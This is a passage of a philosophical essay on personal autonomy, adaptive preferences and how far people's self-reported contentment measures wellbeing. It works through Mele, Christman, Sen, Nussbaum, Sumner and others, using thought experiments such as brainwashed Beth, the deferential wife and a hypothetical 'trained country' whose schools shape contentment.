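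Mele discusses a sprinter on the starting line who hears a shout. If the shout gives her a weak, passing desire not to run, and she has a considered policy of ignoring such shouts, her autonomy is intact. Mele suggests that the case might be quite different if she judged it best not to run but could not control her desire to start. He also notes that Christman applied his rationality requirement only to a person's reflection on how a desire developed, so someone who has since become irrational could still meet his conditions. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted to require present rationality too.

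Christman later replaced resistance with alienation. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he holds that people are autonomous relative to a trait if they would not feel deeply alienated from it when reflecting on it in light of how it came about. To be alienated from a trait is to feel constricted by it, as if by an outside force, and to want to reject it and change it as far as possible. His example is a woman who discovers that she is devoted to revolutionary activities only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disown her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in question. But people can dislike how they acquired a trait without disowning it, as someone may think her parents were too strict and still accept the person she became.

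People can more easily avoid feeling alienated from their traits than fully approve of them, so Christman's test allows for people who regard their own contradictions with irony. He also requires that people be able to change the traits that alienate them, which partly answers Mele's objection about control. In a 2009 version, the imagined reflection must be sustained and take place under a variety of conditions, so a single calm answer would not be enough.

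As before, the reflection must be free of distorting factors. Christman's examples include drugs, torture, intimidation, and an education that severely limits people's opportunities to raise questions and reach minimally independent conclusions. The last example describes the trained country's schools almost exactly. The woman with the small flat would not feel alienated if she learned how her teachers had shaped her, but Christman can discount that reaction because her schooling produced it.

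Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, argues that Christman shifts between treating any alienation as enough to destroy autonomy and requiring deep alienation. The first version makes the new test as demanding as the one it replaced. The second makes it too weak, since it excludes little except a breakdown in which someone can no longer present a settled self to others. Quante also asks whose standards govern the imagined reflection. If they are the woman's own, her training has already shaped the result, but if they are general standards of reasonableness, the test reveals little about her in particular.

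A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that, because Christman's test requires only hypothetical reflection, someone who has never asked what a good life is could count as fully autonomous. The reviewer also sees a tension with Christman's politics. Christman wants citizens to speak for themselves, but a hypothetical test lets other people work out what those citizens would have said.

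Quante instead drops the search for positive conditions and presumes that people are autonomous until someone gives a sufficient reason for doubt in a particular case. This suits surveys, because nobody could examine every respondent's life history. But it only postpones the problem in the trained country, where the same doubt applies to every respondent who went to school.

### The same values with different histories

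Mele's best-known thought experiment, from his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, involves two philosophers. Ann works very long hours because she values philosophy above nearly everything else. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but cares about many other things and works less. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he has brainwashers erase her competing values overnight and install Ann's. Beth wakes up as devoted to philosophy as Ann. She reflects on her life, finds it excellent and has no wish to change it.

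For a structural theorist, if Ann is autonomous, so is Beth, because their present attitudes match. Frankfurt accepted this kind of conclusion about moral responsibility. He held that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it is well integrated with the rest of his mind, "it really does not matter how he got that way". One argument for this view is that nobody controls where their values start. Ann did not choose her genes or her parents, so if Beth is not autonomous because she did not control where her values came from, Ann may not be autonomous either.

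Historical theorists conclude that Ann governs herself and Beth does not. Ann could weigh her devotion to philosophy against other things she cared about, and could have given it up. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to do this and removed the values that would have led her to object. Parents, unlike the brainwashers, usually leave a child able to revise what they taught her. Historical theorists still need to say whether Beth governs herself if she keeps her new values for twenty years and adjusts them as she goes, because by then they look much more like her own.

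Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, gives a darker version, in which an exceptionally nice person, who worked hard to become so, wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer. Many people feel that she is not responsible for what she does that morning. Mele proposes that people are not morally responsible for an action if four things are true:

- for years, their values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing;
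- they were responsible for having those values;
- recent manipulation, to which they did not consent and for which they are not responsible, suddenly and radically changed those values so that the action became attractive; and
- because of this change, they either cannot bring themselves to act otherwise, or can do so only by drawing on other implanted values.

Mele's proposal rules out one kind of bad history but doesn't require that people acquired their values in any particular way. He supports this with the example of Athena, an imaginary adult who magically comes into existence with a full set of beliefs and values and the ability to shed any of them. If such a being is possible, she may hold her values autonomously from the first moment, even though she has never reflected on anything. An investigator who followed Mele would therefore look for signs of manipulation, and would not need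 proof that people had once thought their values through.

The proposal concerns responsibility and does not settle the case of the woman in the trained country, who had no earlier values to erase. Her case is closer to that of JoJo, a character invented by the philosopher Susan Wolf. His father, a sadistic tyrant, brings him up to share his outlook, and JoJo thoroughly approves of the man he has become. Wolf argues that JoJo is neither free nor responsible, because his upbringing damaged his ability to tell right from wrong. On her account, to be free and responsible a person must be able to recognise good reasons, whatever the history of their desires.

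*A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) defends a related view, that autonomy depends first on the ability to track what genuinely matters and only secondarily on authenticity. If the trained country's schools leave pupils unable to see reasons for wanting more, this view would explain what is wrong there. But someone has to say what those reasons are, and an investigator who does so has begun to judge how other people should live.

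### Self-respect and social standing

The philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. She is not trading favours with him. Hill writes that "she tends not to form her own interests, values, and ideals", and when she does form them, she counts them as less important than his. She is glad and proud to serve him, and nobody forces her to.

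On Frankfurt's theory, the deferential wife is autonomous if she is wholehearted, as she seems to be. Marilyn Friedman, who requires people to reflect on their desires and endorse them, also allows that a woman can autonomously choose subservience if it reflects what she most deeply cares about. Friedman adds that such a woman passes the threshold for autonomy but is less autonomous than one who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. On Christman's theory, whether the wife is autonomous depends on how she became deferential and whether she would disown her deference if she understood how it came about.

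Many feminist philosophers consider these answers inadequate and have developed relational theories, which account for how other people and social institutions affect autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* separates procedural theories, such as Friedman's, from substantive ones, which build values into the definition of autonomy. Weakly substantive theories require certain attitudes towards oneself, such as self-respect, while strongly substantive ones don't count some preferences as autonomous because of their content.

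Benson's later work is weakly substantive. He describes an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a physician she trusts, treats her temperament as a mental illness. She can still reason well, and she accepts his diagnosis for reasons that the medical profession respects. But she loses her sense that she is fit to direct her own life, and Benson argues that she therefore loses autonomy. The deferential wife in Hill's example may also lack this sense, but her deference alone doesn't show that she does, since a deferential person can still have a high opinion of herself.

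Andrea Westlund instead asks whether a person is ready to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. Suppose two women in a fundamentalist community both accept a subordinate position. Only one listens and responds to critics, though they do not persuade her. Westlund regards only that woman as self-governing. Hill's wife would almost certainly fail this test, because any reasons she gave would be her husband's. But an articulate believer in an oppressive ideology could pass it easily, including, perhaps, the best pupils in the trained country.

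In strongly substantive theories, the problem is the deference itself. Hill argues that the wife fails to respect herself as a moral equal. Susan Babbitt argues that even with full information and a vivid imagination the wife would still choose deference, because inferiority is part of how she understands herself. Freeing her would therefore take something like a conversion.

Marina Oshana locates the wife's problem entirely in her circumstances rather than in her mind. In Oshana's view, a person is autonomous only if she actually has power over the important matters in her life. The wife lacks autonomy because she is subservient, whether or not she wants to be subservient. A newly released prisoner who longs to return to prison can still be autonomous, because nobody now commands him.

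### Whether these verdicts are disrespectful

Critics reply that it is disrespectful to tell a competent woman who has chosen a traditional life that her choice is not her own. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that these customs limit their education and make them dependent on men, but they value the modesty and social standing that the customs give them. Narayan warns against treating such women as dupes, and would count a normal adult's choice as autonomous unless that person has a serious cognitive or emotional impairment or is coerced outright.

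Such a low standard makes sense for Narayan's purpose, which is to limit the state's power to interfere. It is much less useful for finding out whether a state has shaped people's judgements, since nearly everyone in the trained country would meet it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that theories which deny autonomy to people who freely accept others' authority may reserve it for ways of life that a particular political outlook finds acceptable. Self-rule would then mean ruling oneself correctly. Freyenhagen (2015) explains that liberal theorists try to exclude theories that conflict with reasonable pluralism because such theories might license unwarranted paternalism. An index built on a strongly substantive theory would also give a low score, by definition, to a religious community whose members chose obedience, so the score could not serve as evidence that religion had reduced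 their autonomy.

Some defenders of relational theories deny that calling someone non-autonomous is disrespectful in itself. This reply works better for Oshana than for Babbitt. If the law gives a husband custody of the children and lets him decide when his wife may travel, she can agree that he has this power without conceding that anything is wrong with her judgement. Babbitt's diagnosis is harder for her to accept because it concerns her sense of who she is.

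### What a measurer would have to observe

The theories disagree about Hill's wife partly because they make different facts relevant.

| Theory | Is the contentedly deferential wife autonomous? | What a measurer would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Structural (Frankfurt) | Yes, if she is wholehearted | Her present attitudes towards her own desires |
| Historical (Christman) | Only if she would not disown her deference on undistorted reflection about its origins | How her values formed, and how she responds to learning this |
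| Self-worth (Benson) | Not if she thinks herself unfit to direct her life | Her trust in her own judgement, and how others treat it |
| Answerability (Westlund) | Almost certainly not | What she does when someone asks her to justify her commitments |
| Strongly substantive (Hill, Babbitt) | No | What she prefers and values |
| Social-relational (Oshana) | No | Who controls her money, movements and other important matters |

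Ann and Beth would answer every question about their present attitudes the same way, and if the brainwashers left no trace, Beth could not report what had happened to her.

Even a complete record of a person's history would not show how she would have reacted had she watched her values form. A researcher could get closer to Christman's later test by telling people how they probably came by a value and seeing whether they disown it. But one interview would fall well short of the sustained reflection he has in mind, and in the trained country it might endanger the respondent.

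To apply Oshana's theory, a researcher could look up the laws on custody, property and travel, and ask in a survey who decides how to spend household money. The findings would be the same whether a woman living under these rules hates them or loves them.

Catriona Mackenzie suggests that the rival theories describe separate dimensions of autonomy: the opportunities a person has, the skills she uses to govern herself, and whether she regards herself as entitled to do so. A researcher could score each dimension without deciding which theory is right. Adding the scores would require that decision, because the researcher would have to judge how much freedom to travel makes up for a lack of self-respect.

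## Whether contentment with bad circumstances counts as wellbeing

A researcher who gave Hill's deferential wife a low score for autonomy would still have to decide how to interpret her answer that her life is going well. The same problem arises even when nobody has tried to influence the person. People who have had little for a long time often stop wanting more, and may then rate their lives as highly as people who have plenty.

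### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of an adaptive preference, a preference that has shrunk or shifted to fit the few options a person has. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) explains that Elster is concerned with what caused the change. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he believes he can't have them, not because he has learned anything about them.

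Nobody manipulates the fox, which turns against the grapes only because the vine is too high. But someone could cause this kind of adaptation on purpose. The ruler of the trained country, for example, might make people find plays tedious just by closing the theatres and waiting, even if nobody ever said a word against plays.

Elster contrasts the fox with people who plan their own characters, who know what they cannot have and deliberately try to change what they want. Colburn's example is a woman who is always very hungry and trains herself to like cheap food so she can get as much of it as possible. Elster thinks such planning can support autonomy, while the fox's adjustment undermines it. But the fox and the hungry woman both changed their preferences because their options were limited, so Elster needs a principled way to distinguish them.

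The fox's unawareness of the process can't be enough to make the change in its desires a threat to autonomy. People rarely decide to become hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks that eating and sleeping threaten their autonomy. Guidance by a higher-order desire isn't enough to make a change autonomous, either. Marilyn Friedman describes a wife who does not want to wash the dishes but has a strong desire to have only obedient desires. Colburn points out that this higher-order desire may itself be an adaptation to a society with few openings for independent women.

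Colburn answers that the influence on the fox has to stay hidden to work. He calls an influence covert when it would no longer explain the person's preference if the person knew about it. The fox cannot think "I believe these grapes are sour only because I can't reach them" and go on sincerely believing they are sour, whereas the hungry woman can fully explain why she likes cheap food and still like it.

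This matters for autonomy, which Colburn defines as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to judge on reflection that some things are worth pursuing, and her reflection must be free of influences that would make the decision less her own. Colburn's example of a covert influence is a cinema that flashes single frames of ice-cream advertising during a film. The audience want ice cream and think they want it for its taste. If they learned about the frames, they might find other reasons to want it or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving.

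Covert influence is narrower than the hidden influence by which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation. The man who never noticed that his sister's records gave him a love of jazz was not covertly influenced, because he could learn this and cheerfully agree. The same may be true of the woman in the trained country. She can say that her teachers taught her not to be greedy, that this is why she wants so little, and that she is grateful to them. Colburn claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for people to decide for themselves, and leaves open whether it is sufficient. He could therefore still find fault with the schools, but on some other ground.

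### The case for discounting contentment

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes adaptation as a widely voiced reason for rejecting happiness as an account of wellbeing. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum made the best-known versions of the argument, which has roughly these premises:

1. People who have long had few opportunities often come to want and expect less.
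2. They then complain less than others would in the same circumstances.
3. Their lack of food, health or safety is still a loss to them, however little they complain.
4. A measure of wellbeing should register such losses.

It follows that reported satisfaction is not an adequate measure of wellbeing by itself.

Sen supported the first two premises with a 1944 survey by the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health, described in *Adaptive Preference Formation & Autonomy* (Karavolas, 2017). In the survey, widowers were far more likely than widows to say that their health was poor, although the widows were among the worst-off people in their society and lacked basic nutrition. Nussbaum's examples include Vasanti, who stayed with an abusive husband because she thought abuse was part of a woman's lot, and Jayamma, who accepted lower pay than men for heavier work at a brick kiln.

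Karavolas objects that the widows did not prefer to be ill. They were wrong about how ill they were, so their judgement had adapted, but perhaps not their preferences. A doctor could show a widow that she was undernourished, but no examination would show Jayamma that she was wrong to put up with her wages. The survey is also weak evidence about causes, because the widows may have compared themselves with other widows or thought it improper to complain to an interviewer.

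A comparison over time is more informative. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes women who did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unsanitary, because they knew no other way of living. After a government consciousness-raising programme, they kept flies off their food, washed more often, and protested to the local government for clean water and electricity. They were also much more discontented, so the programme might well have looked like a failure in a satisfaction survey.

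A sceptic could reply that the government had manufactured the discontent. Part of the answer is that the women learned some true things they could check, such as that flies contaminate food. But Nussbaum also says that the programme challenged entrenched preferences on the basis of an idea of good human functioning, so she needs to defend that idea as well as the facts.

Her argument needs such an idea because of the third premise: an observer can't say that someone has suffered a loss she doesn't complain about without a standard other than her complaints. Nussbaum's standard is a list of capabilities that includes bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason and control over one's environment. A thinner standard might be enough for the widows, who presumably wanted to be healthy and wrongly thought they were. Jayamma's case is harder for anyone who thinks people themselves decide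 what is good for them.

None of the four premises mentions autonomy. Jayamma's low pay could be bad for her even if her acceptance of it were entirely her own.

### Reasonable adaptation

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. A runner who loses the use of a leg may lose interest in marathons and take up chess, and she would seem to gain little by continuing to long for them. Everyone has to form preferences from a limited set of options, so limited options alone cannot make a preference defective.

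Bruckner uses an endorsement test, in which the person's own appraisal determines whether an adaptation is good or bad. The runner passes this test, but so does the woman in the trained country. He admits that the idea of reflective endorsement needs more work, because people can endorse irrational preferences even after reflection, and requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding.

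Serene Khader questions whether a person's bad circumstances show that her autonomy is defective. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she wants a definition of adaptive preferences that treats oppressed people as agents who choose reasonably within narrow limits. She thinks such preferences are bad because they do not lead to flourishing lives, which can be true even when the person's autonomy is intact. She opposes Nussbaum and Susan Okin, who she thinks portray women as mere victims of backward cultures.

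If every kiln pays women less and dismisses those who protest, Jayamma may keep quiet because that is her best option. On this approach, her silence then doesn't show that she prefers lower wages. An investigator could find out what she prefers by offering her equal pay. If she took it gladly, she never had an adaptive preference for low wages, and it would have been a mistake to infer one from her silence.

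Khader's approach still requires a standard of flourishing that doesn't depend on what the person currently says. That makes it unattractive to anyone who wants to measure wellbeing by asking people, because investigators can overrule the answers with their own standard.

### Authentic happiness

The philosopher Wayne Sumner tried to explain what is wrong in Sen's cases while leaving each person the authority on her own wellbeing. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, sets out and criticises his theory, according to which wellbeing consists in authentic happiness. An adult has this when:

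- she is happy with her life, which means that she judges it to measure up to her standards and also feels fulfilled by it;
- she is informed, so that her happiness does not rest on false beliefs about parts of her life that clearly matter to her; and
- she is autonomous, so that the values behind her judgement are her own and not the product of, for example, indoctrination or exploitation.

Sumner also holds that nothing can make a person better off unless it enters her experience. He considers her well enough informed if more information would not change her assessment of her life. The last two conditions apply only to beings capable of meeting them. Small children and animals need only be able to enjoy life or suffer from it.

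The information condition is a response to cases like the deceived businessman. He dies believing his family loves him, his town respects him and his company is thriving. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so they could borrow the car, the town wanted his donations, and his partner was embezzling. Sumner denies that this man's contentment settles how well his life went. If the man had learned the truth, he might have called his life a farce, or he might have said it was great anyway. Sumner accepts either verdict and says there is no right answer about which one the man should give.

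Sumner added the autonomy condition because he thought requiring information would not be enough in cases like Sen's beggar or dominated housewife. He wrote that such people have "never had the opportunity to form their own values at all". He did not commit to a theory of autonomy, but he found Christman's conditions on how a desire develops the most promising.

Under Sumner's theory, a woman's rating of her life at 8 out of 10 is authoritative unless there is evidence that she is misinformed or that someone has indoctrinated her. The theory is less clear about what should replace her rating when there is such evidence. If wellbeing is authentic happiness, an indoctrinated person's satisfaction contributes nothing to it, so an analyst might enter the rating as zero. If authenticity only makes reports trustworthy, the analyst should leave the entry blank. For example, if 100 people all rate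 their lives at 8 but 40 of the ratings are inauthentic, the average is 4.8 with zeros and 8 with blanks.

Petersen's most awkward counterexample to Sumner's theory is about misery. A stranger points a gun at your head, says he will shoot on the count of ten, counts to ten and walks away. You have never felt worse, but the gun was a toy, and you would have run off if you had known. Petersen argues that Sumner's theory implies your wellbeing did not fall, because your terror rested on a false belief. The autonomy condition seems to have a similar consequence. If a cult teaches a girl to despise herself, her unhappiness is no more autonomous than the contentment of a girl it teaches to be grateful, yet it would be perverse to deny that her unhappiness is bad for her.

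Sumner could reply that terror and self-loathing are bad for people whatever their causes, just as pain is bad for animals. But then it's not clear why the businessman's enjoyment shouldn't also count, just as an animal's does.

### Poor judgement that nobody caused

The autonomy condition can only help when a person's values aren't autonomous. Hawkins argues in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* that some of the worst judgements people make about their own lives would meet the condition.

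Hawkins develops Sen's example of the dominated housewife. The woman's parents loved her, sent her to a school that taught female subservience every day, and forbade her to talk to neighbours who thought differently. As an adult she is undernourished, often exhausted, lonely and sad. Like Benson's college student, she might not have resisted her training even if she had watched it happening. Hawkins explains that people resist one-sided teaching because they already value open inquiry, but this girl did not yet have that value, and she trusted her teachers. Information might not help her now either, because she could learn exactly how much healthier other women are and still think that their lives would be wrong for her.

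Some people do change their minds when they learn where their values came from. Hawkins cites the film *Water*, in which an Indian widow of the 1930s lives in poverty and isolation because she believes her religion requires it. A young man tells her that families invented the rule to save the cost of feeding widows, and by the end of the film she is helping a child widow escape. Sumner's condition would give the right result for the widow, but not for the dominated housewife if, as Hawkins supposes, she would have accepted her schooling even knowing where her values came from.

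Hawkins's deeper objection is that bad standards can have sources other than social conditioning. She adapts the character Quoyle from the novel *The Shipping News*. In her version, Quoyle's parents do not abuse him, but they admire good looks and assertiveness, and he is awkward and shy. He was also born unusually sensitive to rejection, so he adopts their standards to avoid the pain of disapproval, then fails to meet them for years. He ends up thinking he is worthless and puts up with a wife who steals from him and openly has affairs. A less sensitive child might have grown up in the same house unharmed.

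Hawkins hesitates to call Quoyle's low opinion of himself inauthentic, because nothing about his upbringing looks illegitimate and the opinion comes partly from his own temperament. Learning the facts may not correct this opinion, as talented people with low self-esteem can spend years in therapy despite their successes. Depression can also cause low self-esteem, but a theory that excluded the judgements of depressed people would still include Quoyle's, because he has no psychiatric illness.

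Sumner could also require adequate self-esteem, but Hawkins doubts anyone could say how much is adequate without first deciding which choices are good for people. A theorist who decided that would no longer be deferring to the person's own view. She therefore suggests that a life can be good for someone only if they find it good while living it, but can be bad for them even if they cannot see that it is bad. Under this rule, we could trust a person's low rating of their own life more than a high one.

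Her argument implies that if an analyst removed every survey respondent with indoctrinated values, some of those left would still be content with too little, because people can govern themselves and still judge their own lives badly. It does not show that indoctrination is harmless or that autonomy is unimportant.

### Contentment as a good feeling

Hedonists hold that wellbeing means having more pleasant than unpleasant experience. If a government manufactures contentment, they count it as good for the people who feel it, to the extent that it feels good. The government may still have done wrong by lying to them, taking power over them, or setting them up for later misery.

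Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, finds it hard to accept a similar way of separating the questions, in which a life full of illusion could go very well for the person living it and still be unworthy of a human being. People who discover that their achievements or their friends' affection were a sham feel hurt and angry, which suggests that the reality mattered to how well their lives were going for them.

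Petersen, drawing on the philosopher Fred Feldman, replies that such deceptions usually come out in real life, so people who pity the deceived businessman may be imagining the misery of finding out, which he never suffers. Petersen says people have the same difficulty imagining the happy slave, another standard counterexample to hedonism. This reply weakens the examples but doesn't refute them, because many people who understand that the businessman never finds out would still not want their children to have his life.

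Hedonism also handles some of Sen's cases better than the argument from adaptation suggests. Hawkins's housewife may approve of her life as a whole, but she is tired, lonely and sad on most days, and a survey of daily feelings would detect this. *Capability, Happiness and Adaptation in Sen and J. S. Mill* (2006) finds another utilitarian reply in Mill, who distinguished happiness from mere contentment. Neither reply would help much if the people of the trained country really were cheerful all day, or if a drug made them so.

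Plant, who is sympathetic to hedonism, argues that requiring authenticity cannot save theories on which life satisfaction constitutes wellbeing. In his example, a would-be King of England's rating collapsed overnight, yet he could have been fully informed and free of manipulation on both days. Someone could also autonomously decide that her life is going well because Paris is the capital of France. A theory that excludes such silly standards accepts people's verdicts only when they care about the right things, so it no longer treats them as authorities on their own wellbeing.

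Plant traces the problem to whether a woman's life is going well because she judges that it is, or she judges that it is because it is already going well. He argues that only the second answer avoids making wellbeing a matter of whim. If the second is right, her judgement is evidence about her wellbeing and doesn't create it. A manufactured judgement is then misleading, like a tampered thermometer, and any harm to her must lie in something other than the misleading judgement itself.

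Plant also objects that few animals, and no infants, can assess their lives as a whole. If wellbeing were such an assessment, setting fire to a dog would not make it worse off. Sumner avoids this conclusion by counting enjoyment and suffering for creatures that cannot make the assessment. Plant replies that Sumner thereby concedes that some things are good or bad for a creature whatever it judges, and that a theorist who accepts this might as well become a hedonist. Plant nevertheless recommends using life satisfaction surveys while researchers look for a better measure.

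### A condition, a part or a separate good

Someone who measures both satisfaction and autonomy still has to decide how the two are related. In Nussbaum's example, the programme made the women less content and, let us suppose, more autonomous, so whether it improved their wellbeing depends on the answer.

If wellbeing requires autonomy, as Sumner holds, and the women's earlier contentment was not autonomous, then they lost no wellbeing when they lost that contentment. This would vindicate the programme, but the reasoning is risky. Autonomy comes in degrees, so a measurer would need a threshold below which satisfaction stops counting. Petersen argues that if only wellbeing matters morally, as Sumner believes, then a slight gain for someone whose happiness is authentic takes priority over great happiness for someone whose happiness is not, because inauthentic happiness counts for nothing. Petersen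 makes this point about people who fail the information condition, but it would also apply to people below the autonomy threshold.

Autonomy could instead be one part of wellbeing, alongside health, happiness and other goods. Nussbaum's list suggests this view, since it includes practical reason and control over one's environment as well as bodily health. On this view, the women's contentment was worth something, and they exchanged it for greater gains. This fits the common thought that a contented prisoner is better off than a miserable one but worse off than a contented free person. Anyone measuring wellbeing this way has to decide how much weight each part gets, and some people will score lower for lacking an independence they have never wanted.

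The remaining possibility is that autonomy is a good separate from wellbeing. The satisfaction figures can then be accepted as a record of satisfaction, and a hedonist can say that the programme may have made the women worse off for a time but was worth it. Sumner doubts that anyone would value autonomy so highly if they were convinced that it would enrich nobody's life. Someone who would still value it that highly can condemn the trained country's schools even if every pupil grows up happier because of them. To condemn them, someone who agrees with Sumner has to show that the schools leave the pupils worse off, which can't be learned from their answers to a satisfaction survey.

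## How to tell legitimate value change from manipulation

The village women in Nussbaum's example wanted more after a government programme, while the pupils in the trained country want less after their schooling. In both cases, officials set out to change what people valued, and succeeded. Calling the village programme education and the school indoctrination requires a standard that doesn't just favour the observer's own values. The standard has to be about how people changed, whatever they came to value. A change in values is legitimate if it leaves the person's self-government intact, as learning and reflection usually do.

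The difference between legitimate value change and manipulation is easiest to see in people who end up with the same values. Maya and Leo both found opera boring at twenty and loved it at twenty-two. Maya took evening classes, where the teacher played one aria sung by three singers and asked how the performances differed. Leo's flatmate spent two years slipping a mild euphoric drug into his coffee whenever she played opera.

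Ruth and Simon hold the same strict religious creed. Ruth read its scriptures and its critics for a year, kept her job, and argued about it with her brother, who thinks it is nonsense. Simon went on a weekend retreat with a sect that teaches the creed. His hosts took his phone, woke him several times a night to pray, and told him his family were enemies of his soul, and he never went home.

Most people would say that Maya and Ruth changed legitimately and that Leo and Simon did not. Finding a test that gives this result for the right reasons is surprisingly hard.

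### Why a person's starting values cannot settle it

A change can seem legitimate because the person's earlier values support it. The philosopher Jean Hampton describes a man who wanted to be a clown as a teenager but became an investment banker after his parents discouraged him. One day he quit and went to clown school. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, remarks on how little this man had to learn, since he had wanted the same thing all along. The same reasoning doesn't fit Maya's case, because she had no early love of opera.

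Callard explains the difficulty with a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from a person's old ones, she is only working out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, it reached her by accident or through outside influence, so the change was not her own doing. Suppose Maya had always valued relaxing evenings and discovered that opera provided them. She would then value opera only as a means to relaxation and give it up for anything more relaxing. But if her love of opera had no basis in her existing values, it is hard to say why she is any more responsible for it than Leo is for his.

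Callard answers that people can aspire to values they do not yet have. An aspirant has what Callard calls a proleptic reason (*Proleptic Reasons*, 2016). Maya suspects that opera has something in it that she cannot hear yet, and she thinks the fault is hers. She can already state part of her reason for going to class, perhaps that a friend loves opera or that she has promised herself a good dinner if she stays awake. She will understand the rest only once she loves opera herself. Someone who came just for the dinner would skip the music if they could still have the dinner, whereas Maya would give up the dinner if it stopped helping her to listen.

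An aspirant's standard is the person she is trying to become, not her old values. Callard adds that teachers and friends "assist, rather than substitute for" the learner's own activity. Leo's flatmate, by contrast, did all the work for him.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, objects that the learners she describes have no actual desire to do what they are learning to love, only an intellectual respect for it. The objection seems fair as psychology, because most people who come to love opera probably enjoyed a tune or two from the start. But the dilemma remains, because mild pleasure in a tune does not justify the devotion that comes later.

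The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a related problem about choosing to change. In Paul's sense, a transformative experience alters people's core preferences and teaches them what the experience is like, which they could not have known beforehand. In *Vampires and life decisions*, published by Oxford University Press, Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say they would never go back. As a human you cannot imagine the life well enough to assess it, and once you are a vampire you will assess it with a vampire's preferences. Paul asks which assessment should count, and thinks the decision to have a first child has the same structure.

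The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies, which may well show that choosing a transformative experience can be rational. One is that someone who has helped to bring up a much younger sibling knows something about being a parent. Another is that it can be rational to look inside a mystery box if everyone who has looked was glad, even if none of them can describe what they saw. But people would also be glad they had looked in a box that contained Leo's drug, so their gladness does not show that the change was legitimate.

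### Consent beforehand

Under this test, a change is legitimate if and only if the person understood the process beforehand, including how it might change her, and freely agreed to it. Maya and Ruth nearly meet this condition. Leo and Simon do not, because Leo never agreed to anything and Simon agreed only to a weekend.

A test that accepts any value change a person agrees to with full information wrongly passes a man who corrupts himself in small steps. In a thought experiment that someone put to the researcher Nora Ammann in an online discussion, a peaceful person can take a pill that pays $1 million and makes him 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes him a little more willing to take the next, and after fifty he is halfway to being a mass murderer when he agrees to another. He has full information each time, but his consent depends more and more on values that the pills gave him.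 The test could instead require him to agree to the whole series before taking the first pill, which he would presumably refuse to do.

Ordinary relationships already wrongly fail the test, and that repair makes the problem worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how love changes people through steps that are not transformative in themselves, such as a smile, a coffee and then a dinner. Decades later, the couple have different plans and priorities, but there was never a moment when anyone could have asked them to agree to the whole change. If Paul is right, new parents cannot give fully informed consent either.

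A weaker version would require people to agree only to the process, as Maya did when she signed up for classes without knowing what she would come to love. Whether Simon's change counts as legitimate would then depend on how much his hosts told him about the weekend.

### Approval afterwards

Alternatively, a change could be legitimate if and only if the person is glad of it when they think it over afterwards. All four changes pass this test. For example, Leo is delighted to have discovered opera, and Simon thanks God for the retreat.

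Sunstein and Richard Thaler proposed a similar standard for nudges, which should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, acknowledges that this is ambiguous when the nudge produces the later preference. Suppose customers of one cafeteria see fruit first and come to prefer it, while customers of another see cake first and come to prefer that. If both groups are content, both layouts meet the standard, so the standard doesn't determine which is better. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, extend the point to transformative choices, where people may be happy whichever option they take. They suggest that comparing people's welfare directly might settle such cases, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

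The philosopher Elizabeth Harman explains why being glad about how your life went is weak evidence that it went for the best, even when the gladness is reasonable. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) discusses how little people can infer from the preferences they expect to have after, for example, having a child. A girl who becomes a mother at fourteen will probably love her child and be unable to wish she hadn't had it, but it may still have been better to wait. In *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* (2015), Harman writes that a woman who grew up deaf may reasonably be glad to be who she is, even if a different life would have been better for her. Such judgements may be correct, and Harman doesn't conclude that they are all distorted, but people would be glad whether or not they were correct.

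Judging a change by whether the person approves of it afterwards also wrongly rejects changes that come from learning something they would rather not have learned. A butcher's son reads about how pigs live, checks what he has read, and comes to think that killing them is wrong. He is now at odds with his family and wishes he had never opened the book, even though nobody manipulated him.

### Approval after full disclosure

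A stricter endorsement test counts a change as legitimate if and only if the person would still approve of the new value after learning the full truth about how she came to hold it. It resembles Christman's test of whether people would disown a trait once they understood its history. Maya passes easily. Leo might decide that his love of opera is just a craving and fail, or he might be furious with his flatmate but still approve of loving opera, and pass.

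Simon passes the disclosure test, but he shouldn't. He already knows that his hosts kept him awake and cut him off from his family, and the sect taught him to see this as purification. Disclosure cannot help when the people who influenced someone also taught them to see that influence favourably, which is the problem of manipulated endorsement again.

The test also wrongly fails people who are put off a value by its embarrassing origin. For example, a woman has campaigned for prison reform for twenty years and has read the research on both sides. She learns that a company that sells electronic tags had paid for the book that first interested her, and she gives up the cause in disgust. Her reaction is understandable, but she had long had better reasons for supporting reform than the book.

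### Whether good reasons explain the change

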